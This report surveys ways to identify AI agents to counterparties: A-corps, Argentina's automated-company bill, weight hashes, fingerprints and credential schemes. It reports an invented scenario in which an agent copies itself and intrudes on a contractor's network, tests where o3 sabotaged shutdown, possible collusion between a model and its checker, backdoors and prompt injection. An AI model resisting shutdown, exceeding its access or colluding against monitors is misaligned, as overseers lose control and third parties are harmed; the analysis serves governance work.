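A credential that names the operator identifies an agent by the person or company that answers for it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this "thin" identity. It argues that the law will also need "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals so that a court can sanction the unit that did the harm.

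They illustrate the problem with an invented incident set in 2030. Someone lets Claude, Anthropic's assistant, speed up their slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model, and sends small open-source Qwen models to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The decision is logged under a build of Claude that nobody claims, and the Qwens no longer exist. Thin identity would mean tracing each action to a human, much as banks have to know who their customers are. That is already difficult, because users who fear liability have a reason to hide and starting another instance is far easier than forging a passport.

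### Why not just hold the operator liable?

Some operators are abroad, insolvent or dead, but Arbel and colleagues think operator liability would fall short even if every operator were solvent and easy to find. They compare an agent to a Walmart employee who kills someone. The law may hold Walmart liable if it hired or supervised him carelessly, but it also punishes the employee, who knew what he was planning and could have prevented the death by not acting. An AI agent likewise makes many decisions that no human reviews, and reviewing them all would cancel the savings from using one.

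This argument somewhat underrates operator liability. An operator who must pay for every harm, even without being careless, can respond by using agents less or keeping them away from risky work. Liability can therefore reduce harm even when nobody could have foreseen the particular mistake.

The comparison also assumes that a sanction would change what an agent does. Critics object that an AI, unlike an employee who fears prison, fears nothing. Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't depend on fear or desire. They define an agent as anything that behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about some result, and they argue that such a system will change course when a fine would put that result out of reach. They have built an online simulation that lets readers watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. Such a demonstration can show that a model takes account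 of a penalty it has been told about, but it is weaker evidence that an agent halfway through a long task will consider a penalty nobody has mentioned.

### Which AIs count as one?

Arbel and colleagues use a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why it matters which units the law treats as agents. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If instead each twin is content whenever either gets her way, Anna may confess to Betty's offences, or give her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, so applying it requires knowing how their goals are related.

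Sharing weights doesn't determine whether AI agents count as one or many, just as sharing genes doesn't determine this for some plants. Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. It makes sense to count Pando as one organism when studying its genes and as 47,000 trees when felling them. As the table shows, different tests of sameness also give different results for the pump firm's agent.

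| Pair | Same weights? | Shared context or memory? | Assigned goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the firm's instances, bargaining with different suppliers | Yes | Shared memory, separate conversations | Nearly the same |
| The firm's agent and a supplier's agent that rents the same model | Yes | Neither | Opposed on price |
| The firm's agent before and after the vendor's new version | No | Same memory and system prompt | The same |
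| A model call that drafts an order and another that checks it | Yes | Shared context, if the checker reads the whole conversation | Opposed by design |

Even the last column lists only the goals that people assigned, but training may have given the models other tendencies. For example, if a developer rewarded two calls for their joint success, they may keep helping each other after an operator sets one to check the other. Models with a common training history might also coordinate without exchanging messages, because each model's behavior is a good predictor of the other's. A supplier can't observe these tendencies from outside.

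Arbel and colleagues favour an approach they trace to John Locke, which groups beliefs and desires into one agent when they work together to produce action. They concede that it is hard to apply to swarms, to teams of models from different developers, and to copies that share only part of an original's history. The approach also leaves open how much of an agent an owner can replace before the original is gone, which is what the bearing maker wants to know about the pump firm's agent.

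Some evidence suggests that models take copies of themselves into account when they face a shutdown. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that the machine held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again, the models that already resisted did so more. This could mean that some models are less inclined to resist a shutdown when copies survive. But the new wording also made the shutdown sound more final and more important, which alone may explain the increase.

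### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues leave open which AIs belong together and propose a legal form that they expect to make AIs sort themselves into groups. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AIs run. It can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners' names go on record, and a change of ownership takes effect only once it is publicly recorded. In this report's terms, an A-corp is an unusual kind of operator.

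The owner gives a private key to a managing AI, which can then spend the A-corp's money or bind it to a contract. The manager can issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs, much like the delegation tokens of South and colleagues. A supplier checks the signature on an order against a national registry of public keys. The registry could also publish the limits on each key.

Whatever an AI does under the A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's act. The A-corp can't escape a contract by arguing that a subordinate AI exceeded its instructions, because the subordinate has no separate legal identity. This is simpler for suppliers than the rules on actual and apparent authority, although an A-corp whose key is stolen could lose everything.

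The scheme works best for transactions, where both sides want a signature. An agent that breaks into a network has no reason to sign, and without a signature the law doesn't attribute the intrusion to the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues accept that the market won't solve this problem. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, a dishonest agent can present false credentials, and some buyers and sellers prefer not to know who they are dealing with. They therefore want the law eventually to require A-corp registration for agents that take significant public actions, and to make businesses check it. A business that failed to check might share the liability. The owner's name could stay hidden from suppliers until an investigation.

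Seizing assets deters an A-corp only if it has enough to lose. Suppose an A-corp can gain G from a fraud, a court catches it with probability p, and a court that catches it takes the gain and all its other assets, A. The fraud pays on average if

(1 − p)G > pA.

An A-corp that stands to gain 20,000 and has a one-in-two chance of getting caught will be deterred only if it has more than 20,000 in other assets. If the chance is one in five, it needs more than 80,000. Owners have a reason to keep less than that in the A-corp, because under Arbel and colleagues' proposal they would normally lose only what they had invested. Courts could still hold an owner personally liable for leaving the A-corp with too little capital, mixing its money with their own or using it to hide fraud.

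### Would scarce resources produce coherent goals?

The claim that A-corps would supply thick identity rests on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. An AI needs money and, above all, computing power, whatever its goals. If an A-corp owns these resources, the AI managing it has a strong reason to protect them, and so to give broad permissions only to AIs that share its goals.

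In their example, one Claude instance is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance holds the key. It might let the Copenhagen instance compare prices for a car to the airport, then give it more permissions if it proves reliable. The Copenhagen instance goes along with this because it can achieve nothing without resources. Managers will sometimes trust the wrong AI, and the two will then race to spend the A-corp's money on different ends. Such an A-corp soon can't pay for computing power and stops operating. Over time, the argument goes, the A-corps that survive will be those whose AIs pursue a coherent set of goals.

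But a human owner can keep a badly run A-corp going by adding money, and an owner who withdraws the profits leaves the managing AI with less to protect. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take all the assets and close the A-corp. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might instead let the AIs spend some of the money on the AIs' own goals, as a kind of salary.

Selection also takes time, and suppliers would bear some of the losses when A-corps fail. Registration is no evidence that a new A-corp's goals are coherent, because selection hasn't tested it yet. An A-corp with coherent goals can also be a fraud. Its honesty therefore has to come from the threat of seizure, which is weak when the A-corp has little to lose or is unlikely to be caught.

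The problem is harder if thousands of A-corps rent the same few models. Copies of one model in two A-corps might resemble the twins who are content when either succeeds, so seizing one A-corp's assets would not deter them. Arbel and colleagues claim their scheme works whether or not AIs care about their copies, but only if the copies are in the same A-corp. They expect competition to favour AIs that care about their own A-corp. That is possible, but neither the legal form nor the registry exists yet, so the prediction rests on an analogy with human firms. The analogy is imperfect because competing firms have different people as managers, while competing A-corps could be run by copies of the same model.

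### Could A-corps make things worse?

One worry is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to rebel, and that an A-corp would help it gather the resources. Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp's wealth is visible and open to seizure, that a legal route to wealth makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would help defend an order they profit from. But seizure works only while courts are stronger than the A-corp, and the worry is about what happens when they no longer are. The other A-corps may not help much if they run on the same model as the rebel.

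Another worry is that A-corps would accumulate so much wealth that humans lose influence. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation may otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could bar them from critical sectors. This assumes that wealthy A-corps would not use their money to influence voters or governments.

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) raises the possibility that an agent could have an identity of its own. It starts from law professor Shawn Bayern's demonstration that anyone can in effect give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. The algorithm could then exercise the company's rights, which in the United States include owning property and spending money on political campaigns. It could also form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of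 them.

LoPucki argued that companies controlled by algorithms would have their greatest advantage in crime, because an algorithm can't be arrested or deterred by punishment. The company would give the algorithm an identity to trade under while concealing that no human was in control. He thought governments would struggle to stop this because most types of company allow algorithmic control, companies can easily move to another jurisdiction, and many American states sell companies without learning who controls them. States also compete for incorporation fees, and he expected this competition to leave no meaningful regulation.

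Arbel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. Because AIs will act in the economy anyway, they would prefer AIs to do so through companies with named owners and assets a court can seize. To deal with companies that move abroad, they would make registration a condition of access to American markets and computing power. Their A-corp removes the anonymity central to LoPucki's case, provided the ownership records are accurate. Accurate records may be hard to get, since by their own account the US Treasury now exempts companies formed in the United States from reporting their real owners.

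They say less about an A-corp that misbehaves and returns under a new name. They list this evasion and single catastrophic harms among the important objections, but don't fully answer either. They do note that registering and funding each new A-corp would cost money.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina may become the first country to legislate for companies of roughly this kind. Its government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026, and La Nación's *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina* (2026) gives its Senate file number as 193/26. The deregulation ministry told the newspaper that an AI agent needs its own assets and limited liability to take real risks. According to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*, the bill defines an automated company as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no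 employees for ordinary operations. Such a company must have "Automatizada" in its name. The bill was still in committee around late September.

President Javier Milei has promoted the plan as creating "non-human corporations", but according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, the bill would require an automated company to have a human administrator to oversee it and would make the company liable for damage its AI caused. Administrators could let AI make decisions but would remain responsible for supervising the results.

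The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the inventors of the A-corp, replies that this is a danger only if the law has no way to identify who is acting. It faults the bill for including no registry of keys and no disclosure of the people who ultimately own an automated company. A victim could sue the company whose agent caused the harm, but might never find out which company that was.

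The bill also fits LoPucki's account of governments competing for companies. A presidential representative told CNA that the aim was to make Argentina attractive to automated companies, and the ministry told La Nación that its model was Ireland's success with foreign firms. A government that wants to attract companies has some reason to keep disclosure rules light.

### What would a supplier learn from an A-corp?

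Suppose the pump firm moves its purchasing agent into an A-corp with 50,000 in the bank. The bearing maker would then know that this money is available to pay for the agent's orders, whichever model is running. A weight hash or deployment digest doesn't identify any assets a creditor could seize, and an operator's name alone doesn't show whether the operator has set aside money for the agent's debts.

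The bearing maker could still be worse off than before. At present it can claim payment for the bearings against all the pump firm's assets, including the factory and the stock. After the move, its claim would normally be limited to the A-corp's assets, so it would be wise to ask the firm for a guarantee. An A-corp is more useful to a supplier when the alternative is an agent with no traceable operator.

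The supplier would also need to know what the A-corp owns and owes. The registry that Arbel and colleagues describe records owners, keys and permissions, but not assets. A bank statement would help, though the owner could withdraw the money the next day unless the law required a minimum balance or the bank held a deposit for suppliers.

If the ownership of A-corps were publicly recorded, clients could see when one was sold, unlike the clients in Tadelis's model of traded names. The record would not show a change of AI model, because the owner could give the new managing AI the same key.

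## What does a hash of the model weights tell a counterparty?

A weight hash would show the bearing maker that the pump firm had switched to a different AI model, which a register of owners wouldn't. Free tools for computing and signing such hashes already exist, although they are mainly meant to protect people who download models, not people who trade with agents.

### From a folder of files to a signed list

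A large model usually comes as a folder. It holds the weights, configuration files that describe the architecture, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a common format for signing such folders, OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). The process works roughly like this:

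1. The signing program can split large files into shards, which are pieces of a fixed size, to speed up the hashing.
2. It hashes each file or shard, typically with the SHA-256 function.
3. It writes the results into a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest with an entry for each file, giving its path and its hash.
4. The signer signs the whole manifest and publishes the signature as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
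5. The recipient hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

In *change default shard size to 1GB*, the contributor spencerschrock (2025) chose 1 GB as the default after benchmarks with speed gains of 5% to 87%. At that size, the manifest for a 131 GB model would have more than 130 entries. According to PyPI's *rh model signing*, a command in the tool outputs a single digest for a whole model folder.

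That digest depends on conventions, so two people with identical files will produce different manifests if they use different shard sizes or leave out different files. IBM's *Signature verification*, for instance, tells users to skip the housekeeping files of Git, the version-control program. A scheme that uses the digest as an identifier has to set the same rules for everyone.

Whether a hash matches also depends on which files it covers. An OMS signature normally covers the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights. If it also covers the folder's documentation, correcting a typo there will break the match. A hash of the weight files alone avoids this problem but would miss a changed tokenizer. It could also miss some attacks. Google (2025) warns that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model's architecture or, in some file formats, hide code that runs when the model is loaded.

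### Who signs released models?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models but still describes the feature as experimental. The example in NVIDIA's announcement is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but it isn't confirmation from Meta that they match what Meta released.

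Others must be able to link a signing key to its owner. NVIDIA publishes a certificate for this purpose, while IBM uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the signer logs in with an existing account and gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the certificate and signature in a public log, so a rogue employee can't release a model in the company's name unnoticed, provided somebody reads the log. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* advises signers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

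A valid signature rules out tampering after the signing. If someone poisoned the training data beforehand, the signature will be just as valid.

### Test results, recalls and closed weights

A hash lets other people attach claims to an exact set of weights. For example, a testing laboratory could sign a statement that the model with a given hash misread 2% of the orders in a purchasing test. The vendor then couldn't pass that result off as one for a later model with the same name. A hash on GPT-4's system card would have exposed the mismatch that Chan and colleagues pointed out.

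The hash doesn't stop the laboratory from lying. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves recipients to decide whose claims to trust before they check any signature, and to trust an author less after a false claim. A certificate from a regulator or an insurer could work the same way.

Fingerprints also help with recalls. If a developer discovers a backdoor in one release, it can publish that release's fingerprint, and anyone who holds the files can check whether they have it. A model's name is too coarse for this because several builds can share it. The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is a build of Llama 3.1 tagged "bf16-tool-calling-fix", which suggests that an earlier build under the same name had trouble calling tools. That problem would matter a good deal to anyone taking orders from an agent.

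A hash can also commit a developer to weights that outsiders can't inspect. The developer publishes the hash when it releases a closed model and keeps the weight files. If a dispute arises two years later, a court or an auditor can demand the files and hash them. The developer can't substitute a better-behaved model, because its hash wouldn't match. Publishing the hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, though anyone who already has a copy of a model can check whether it matches.

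A hash commits a developer to particular weights only if the developer publishes it in a dated public record and says which product and period it covers. Otherwise the developer could publish fifty hashes and later pick the most convenient one. The developer also has to keep the weight files, because the model can't be recovered from the hash. Even then, the hash can confirm only which weights the developer stored, not which model answered its customers.

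### When the hash changes and the behaviour doesn't

Converting a model to another file format changes its hash even if every weight keeps its value. The pump firm's move to a host with lower precision also changes the hash, though lower precision often has little effect on the answers. A developer could also reorder the units inside a network and rearrange the connections to match, which would completely change the hash while the model still computed the same function.

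Adapters show the difficulty most clearly. Much fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's calculations. In a common design, LoRA, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A. Where the original model uses a large matrix W, the adapted model uses

W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, contains about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

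An operator can add BA to W once and save the result as a new model, or keep the adapter in its own file and apply it while the model runs. The two behave identically apart from rounding, but only merging changes the hash of the weight files. If the pump firm fine-tuned its model with a separate adapter, the bearing maker would see the old hash and might conclude that the model hadn't changed.

A scheme could require operators to hash their adapters too, but that would still leave out everything else outside the weights, such as the pump firm's prompt, tools, scaffold and safeguards. Some changes to these can affect behaviour more than a new version of the model. The signing format could cover some of these parts too, since NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies it to folders of instructions and scripts for agents.

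### One hash, a million agents

Even a perfectly chosen hash identifies a type of model, not an individual agent. Suppose a million agents run on the same weights and one of them defrauds the bearing maker. If the bearing maker keeps its records by weight hash, it has to either lower its opinion of the other 999,999 agents or overlook the fraud. The threat of a bad record deters nobody, because the operator responsible bears only about a millionth of the blame.

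Shared records do help with faults in the model itself. If the model tends to confuse metric and imperial thread sizes, one supplier's complaint is useful to every other supplier that deals with an agent running on that model.

An operator can make an agent identifiable by giving it a private key to sign its messages. But the key doesn't identify the agent's weights, and the operator can switch to a different model while keeping the same key. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) tries to link the two by computing an agent's weights from its private key. The agent runs on a test network of Solana, a public blockchain (a shared record that many computers check and none can alter alone).

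A standard function called HKDF stretches the agent's 32-byte secret into 1,664 random-looking bytes, which become its 416 weights. The same secret yields the agent's public key. At registration, the agent submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the public key and the hash of the weights both come from the same secret without revealing that secret. The blockchain stores the hash permanently.

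At every later step, the agent submits a signature and another proof. The proof shows that the agent started from its last recorded state and computed the next one using weights with a particular hash. The program on the blockchain accepts the step only if that hash matches the one from registration. The signature stops an outsider who has copied the weights but not the key. The hash check is meant to stop the operator, who has the key, from running different weights and signing their output.

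In Suzuki's tests, the blockchain rejected a step made with substituted weights. It also rejected the second of two steps that continued from the same state, so the agent couldn't split into two accepted histories under that registration. One agent completed 166 steps over 2.36 days without a rejection, and its program resumed correctly after two restarts. Suzuki scripted the attacks himself, so the tests show that the checks work against those attacks, but not that a determined adversary would fail.

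What this means for agents like the pump firm's depends partly on the size of the network. Suzuki's has 416 weights, and a model with 7 billion has about 17 million times as many. Each proof for the tiny network took about 39 seconds on a graphics card, and Suzuki expects the time to grow roughly in line with the computation once the network is large. He acknowledges that for a network of 416 weights, it would take less work to publish the weights and let everyone repeat the calculation.

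Another obstacle, which faster hardware wouldn't remove, is that the weights are untrained random numbers. Training adjusts a useful model's weights to data, so they can't also be the output of a fixed function of a key. An extension lets the agent replace its weights with new ones derived from the same key, but this isn't learning either. Suzuki leaves learnable weights to future work. For agents built on language models, he suggests tying identity to a signed stream of prompts and memories instead of to the weights, so that the identity could continue even if someone replaced the underlying model at every step.

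A counterparty still has to take several things on trust under this design. The secret sits unencrypted on one machine, and anyone who copies it can act as the agent, with no way to recover the identity. The operator can halt the agent at any time, and can register the same key again under another program or on another blockchain. The proofs depend on a large body of software working correctly and on a one-time setup whose secret values someone had to destroy. Inputs are also a weak point, because in the runs where a designated key had to sign data about the agent's surroundings, the operator held that key. Suzuki also states that the link between key and weights does not limit behaviour. A supplier would know that the same network was acting under the same key, but would still have to find out whether that network was good at buying bearings.

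### Could family resemblance replace an exact match?

An exact hash can't show how similar two models are. Researchers have developed measures that can, often to settle whether one company has copied another's model. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), the figure was hard to interpret until people could compare it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models.

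Their tool tests whether one model descends from another by comparing samples of their weights. One of its measures is the cosine similarity between the two sets of sampled weights, which is 1 when they are identical up to scale and near 0 when they are unrelated. A copy of Mistral-7B with most weights stored in about 4 bits scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. An exact hash would have found no match in either case. The tool combines this measure with three others into a probability of descent, and needs to read only 100 to 300 MB of a model of about 15 GB.

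Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose origins their publishers had documented. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time, and reported no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The threshold for reporting a match was a probability of 0.90. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. They describe this as an absence of errors at a small scale, and say that the exact probabilities are less reliable than the rankings.

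The main weakness of recalls by hash is that a fine-tuned or compressed copy of a backdoored model may well contain the backdoor, but its hash won't be on the recall list. Publishers' records often won't identify these copies, because over 60% of models on Hugging Face list no parent, according to a finding that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. A lineage test could flag such copies. It can also distinguish the parents of a merged model, which is made by averaging the weights of several others. For one model that its maker had blended in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

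A warning about a parent model can reasonably carry over to its child, but a clean test result can't, because similar weights are a poor guide to similar behaviour. One fine-tuned version of Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to its parent, and the tool mistook it for a copy stored at a different precision. Bin Adil and Aamir say that at 4 bits, the noise from compression can look the same as the effect of light fine-tuning. The bearing maker would most want to separate these two cases, because compression is usually harmless, while fine-tuning may have changed how the agent behaves. In a more extreme example, the fingerprint in *SELF* (2025) still placed a Llama 2 model close to the original after fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's performance.

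That is a success by the standards of this research, because a developer looking for stolen copies wants a fingerprint that survives whatever the thief does to the model. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests its fingerprint against fine-tuning, merging, pruning (removing parts of a network to make it smaller) and changes to the system prompt. A supplier trying to predict an agent's behaviour would want to know about several of those changes.

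Similarity between weights is also an awkward test of whether an agent keeps its identity. Suppose an agent keeps its identifier as long as each new set of weights has a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the previous set, which allows an angle of about 8 degrees between them. Eleven such steps in the same direction add up to 89 degrees, so the last set would be almost unrelated to the first, although every step followed the rule. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much less than this, but an operator who wanted to replace its original model could do so gradually and keep the identifier. Comparing every version with the original prevents this drift, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off.

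How well a fingerprint survives depends on the fingerprinting method and on how the model was changed. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a new fingerprint scored close to 1 for all the fine-tuned models tested, while the cosine similarity of the weights dropped clearly for some of them and fell almost to zero after pruning.

Developers implant other fingerprints by training the model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. They can then test a suspected copy without seeing its weights. *DNF* (2026) tested several of these fingerprints after two further rounds of fine-tuning. HashChain's success rate fell to 0%, while IF's stayed at 100%. Yet in *EverTracer* (2025), HashChain held up fairly consistently under four kinds of pruning, so a fingerprint that survives one kind of change may not survive another. Under the most realistic kind of pruning, the best result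 in that paper was 72%, for the method it proposes.

Deliberate evasion is harder to withstand than ordinary editing. Bin Adil and Aamir note that reordering or rotating the weights defeats three of their four measures, and that published attacks have beaten fingerprints previously thought robust. Comparing weights also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an older one's answers. The new model shares no weights with the old one, though it may pick up many of its habits, including bad ones.

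## What does an identity that covers the whole deployment tell a counterparty?

A deployment digest would reveal the changes to the pump firm's agent that a weight hash misses, but it would also change far more often.

### From a list of parts to a single hash

To build a digest, the firm first lists the eight parts of its purchasing agent: the model version, the settings, the system prompt, the safeguards, three tools (for searching catalogues, writing to suppliers and placing orders) and the scaffold. The firm rents its model, so the first entry is the vendor's name for the version, or a weight hash if the vendor publishes one.

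Each entry then goes into a fixed format, because two files with the same meaning will have different hashes if their spacing or the order of their fields differs. *AgentDID* (2026), a system for authenticating agents, sorts the field names and removes white space in its records of an agent's conversations before it applies SHA-256.

Finally, the firm hashes each of the eight entries and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes, then repeats the process to get two, then one. This last hash, the root, is the deployment digest, and the firm signs it.

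Suppose the firm edits one line of the prompt to raise the agent's spending limit from 20,000 to 25,000. Four of the tree's fifteen hashes change:

| Level of the tree | Number of hashes | The hash that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single parts | 8 | System prompt |
| Pairs | 4 | System prompt and safeguards |
| Halves | 2 | Model, settings, system prompt and safeguards |
| Root | 1 | The deployment digest |

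The firm can still prove that the ordering tool is the same as before. It sends the bearing maker the tool's definition and three hashes: one for the scaffold, one for the pair of other tools, and one for the half of the tree that contains the prompt. The bearing maker hashes the definition, combines the result with the other three hashes, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root, all without seeing the prompt. With only eight parts, a plain list of hashes would do almost as well, but with 1,024 parts the firm would send ten extra hashes using a tree and 1,023 using a list.

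If the firm also reveals the hash of each part, the bearing maker can see that only the prompt has changed, but not whether the firm raised the spending limit or corrected a comma.

### A program, a face and a chain of proofs

A thief who copies an agent's private key can run a different program and sign whatever it produces. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the program part of the identity. Its AgentID combines a cryptographic commitment to the program's binary (the file the computer runs), a hash of a profile, the owner's user ID and a readable name. The profile contains a template of the owner's face, rules of behaviour and security policies. A contract on the Ethereum blockchain stores the AgentID and links it to the owner. A separate check has confirmed the owner's real identity without publishing it.

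The agent proves its identity with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly, without revealing the private inputs. The proof covers three things:

1. **The operator's face.** Software turns a camera image into a list of 128 numbers. The proof establishes that these numbers are close enough to the stored template.
2. **The profile.** The proof establishes that the profile on the agent's machine has the hash recorded on the blockchain.
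3. **Each turn of the conversation.** The proof establishes that the program correctly handled the language model's reply and that the reply came from a particular server, such as OpenAI's. It also verifies the previous proof, so nobody can skip or reorder a step.

On a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory, proving the face check took 15 seconds, the profile 31 seconds, and each of three conversational turns 38 to 40 seconds. The total was about 2 minutes 42 seconds, although running the program took less than 20 milliseconds per step. Checking a proof took at most 93 milliseconds. The proof grew by about 250 KB per step, to 1.2 MB, although an appendix to the paper describes its size as constant. If these trends continued, a negotiation of a hundred turns would take the pump firm more than an hour to prove, and the final proof would be about 25 MB.

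Registering an agent cost 507,763 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Updating its record cost 128,837, about a quarter as much.

These tests measured overhead, and the paper argues that the design is secure without testing it against attacks. The face check appears to have a gap, because the proof takes both the camera's numbers and the stored template as private inputs. Someone who controls the machine and can read the template could submit it in place of a camera image. The check is also awkward for companies, because it requires one person's face and an agent may belong to a group, as the paper's sample AgentID belongs to the sales division of a laptop retailer. The agent has to verify its operator before sensitive operations, so a firm whose agent orders parts overnight might need someone at the camera. If the manager whose face is on file left, the new template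 would change the AgentID.

The proof also wouldn't show the bearing maker which weights had produced the model's reply. The agent calls its model over the internet, so the bearing maker would learn only which company's server had sent the reply.

### Credentials that lapse when the tools change

An agent can also gain new powers while its program stays the same. Many agents find tools as they run, through plugin marketplaces or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is certified to write and test code and then acquires a web browser. Its credentials would remain valid under existing schemes, including Binding Agent ID.

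Zhou distinguishes an agent's capabilities from its context. A language model reads both tool definitions and conversation as text, but the tools determine which actions are possible, while the conversation influences which ones the agent chooses. Tools change fairly rarely, so a change in them can reasonably require fresh approval. Zhou's certificate names the model, its provider and its version, and contains a hash of a list giving each tool's identifier, version, code hash and permissions. Whenever the agent requests access to something, the verifier hashes the current list of tools and refuses if the result doesn't match the hash in the certificate.

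The pump firm's new payment tool would void the certificate, but raising the spending limit in the system prompt would not, because the certificate has no field for the prompt.

The checks are fast. Hashing a list of ten tools took about 5 microseconds, and verifying a chain of certificates took about 97. In a pipeline of five agents that made live calls to Anthropic's Claude, the whole framework, including a tamper-evident log, added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds. It raised no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs and caught all seven staged attacks, including one in which an agent used a different Claude model from the one on its certificate. Three comparison set-ups (no protection, OAuth and ordinary activity logs) caught none. Zhou chose attacks that violate the rules the framework enforces, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be against an independent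 attacker. The framework could not block instructions hidden in a tool's output, but it could trace them afterwards.

Zhou also claims that one form of the framework generates proofs about 690 times faster than Binding Agent ID. The comparison assumes that Binding Agent ID spends about 120 seconds proving the model's entire calculation. But Lin and colleagues' agent calls a remote model, and their reported times are for the program around it.

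A list of tools is least informative about the most powerful ones. As Zhou acknowledges, a certificate can show that an agent can run code, but not what code it will run.

### A checksum inside the access token

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) puts a checksum of the agent's configuration into its access token, the signed pass that a program presents when it uses another service. (JWT stands for JSON Web Token, a common format for such passes.) The main aim is to distinguish between agents that run inside one program and share its credentials. A draft specification of the design, *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025), describes a software-patching system in which a low-privilege classifying agent tricks a high-privilege patching agent into altering critical files.

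For the pump firm, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The firm registers the agent with an authorization server. The agent's checksum is a SHA-256 hash of its system prompt, tools and model settings.
2. A small library, the shim, runs alongside the agent and recomputes the checksum.
3. When the agent wants to place an order, the shim sends the checksum to the server. If it matches the registered one, the server issues a token for that step of an approved workflow.
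4. The shim also derives a key for each agent, so that another agent in the same program can't reuse the token.

The published evidence is thin. Goswami reports that a Python prototype blocked every threatening request. The added delay was below one millisecond according to the paper's abstract, but below two according to its list of contributions. Goswami leaves the full evaluation to a later journal article. The draft specification and its revised version, *Agentic JWT Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), both cite the paper for the experiments. Goswami submitted the draft as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has applied for a patent on the design.

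A bigger problem for the bearing maker is that the shim runs on the pump firm's machine. The design treats the agent's program as untrusted and the shim inside it as trusted, which makes sense for a company worried that an outsider will trick its own agents. A supplier also has to consider a dishonest operator, who could alter the shim to report the old checksum. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases of developers impersonating their own agents for financial gain. Goswami offers optional hardware attestation, which would make tampering with the shim harder.

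Even an honestly reported checksum can match while an attacker controls the agent. *TessPay* (2026), which describes a payment system that uses Agentic JWT, acknowledges that prompt injection may get past static checksums. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a supplier's catalogue. These instructions don't change the system prompt or the tools, so the checksum still matches. Limiting the token to an approved workflow would stop actions outside it, such as deleting files, but an order for ten times too many bearings may look like an ordinary step.

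None of these identities covers everything on the pump firm's list:

| Part | Lin and colleagues | Zhou | Goswami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No; proofs identify the server | Provider, name and version | Settings |
| System prompt | Only if the program or profile contains it | No | Yes |
| Tools | Only those built into the program | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffold | Yes | No | No, though the shim has its own checksum |
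| Memory | No, but proofs link each state to the next | No | No |

### Memory that changes every day

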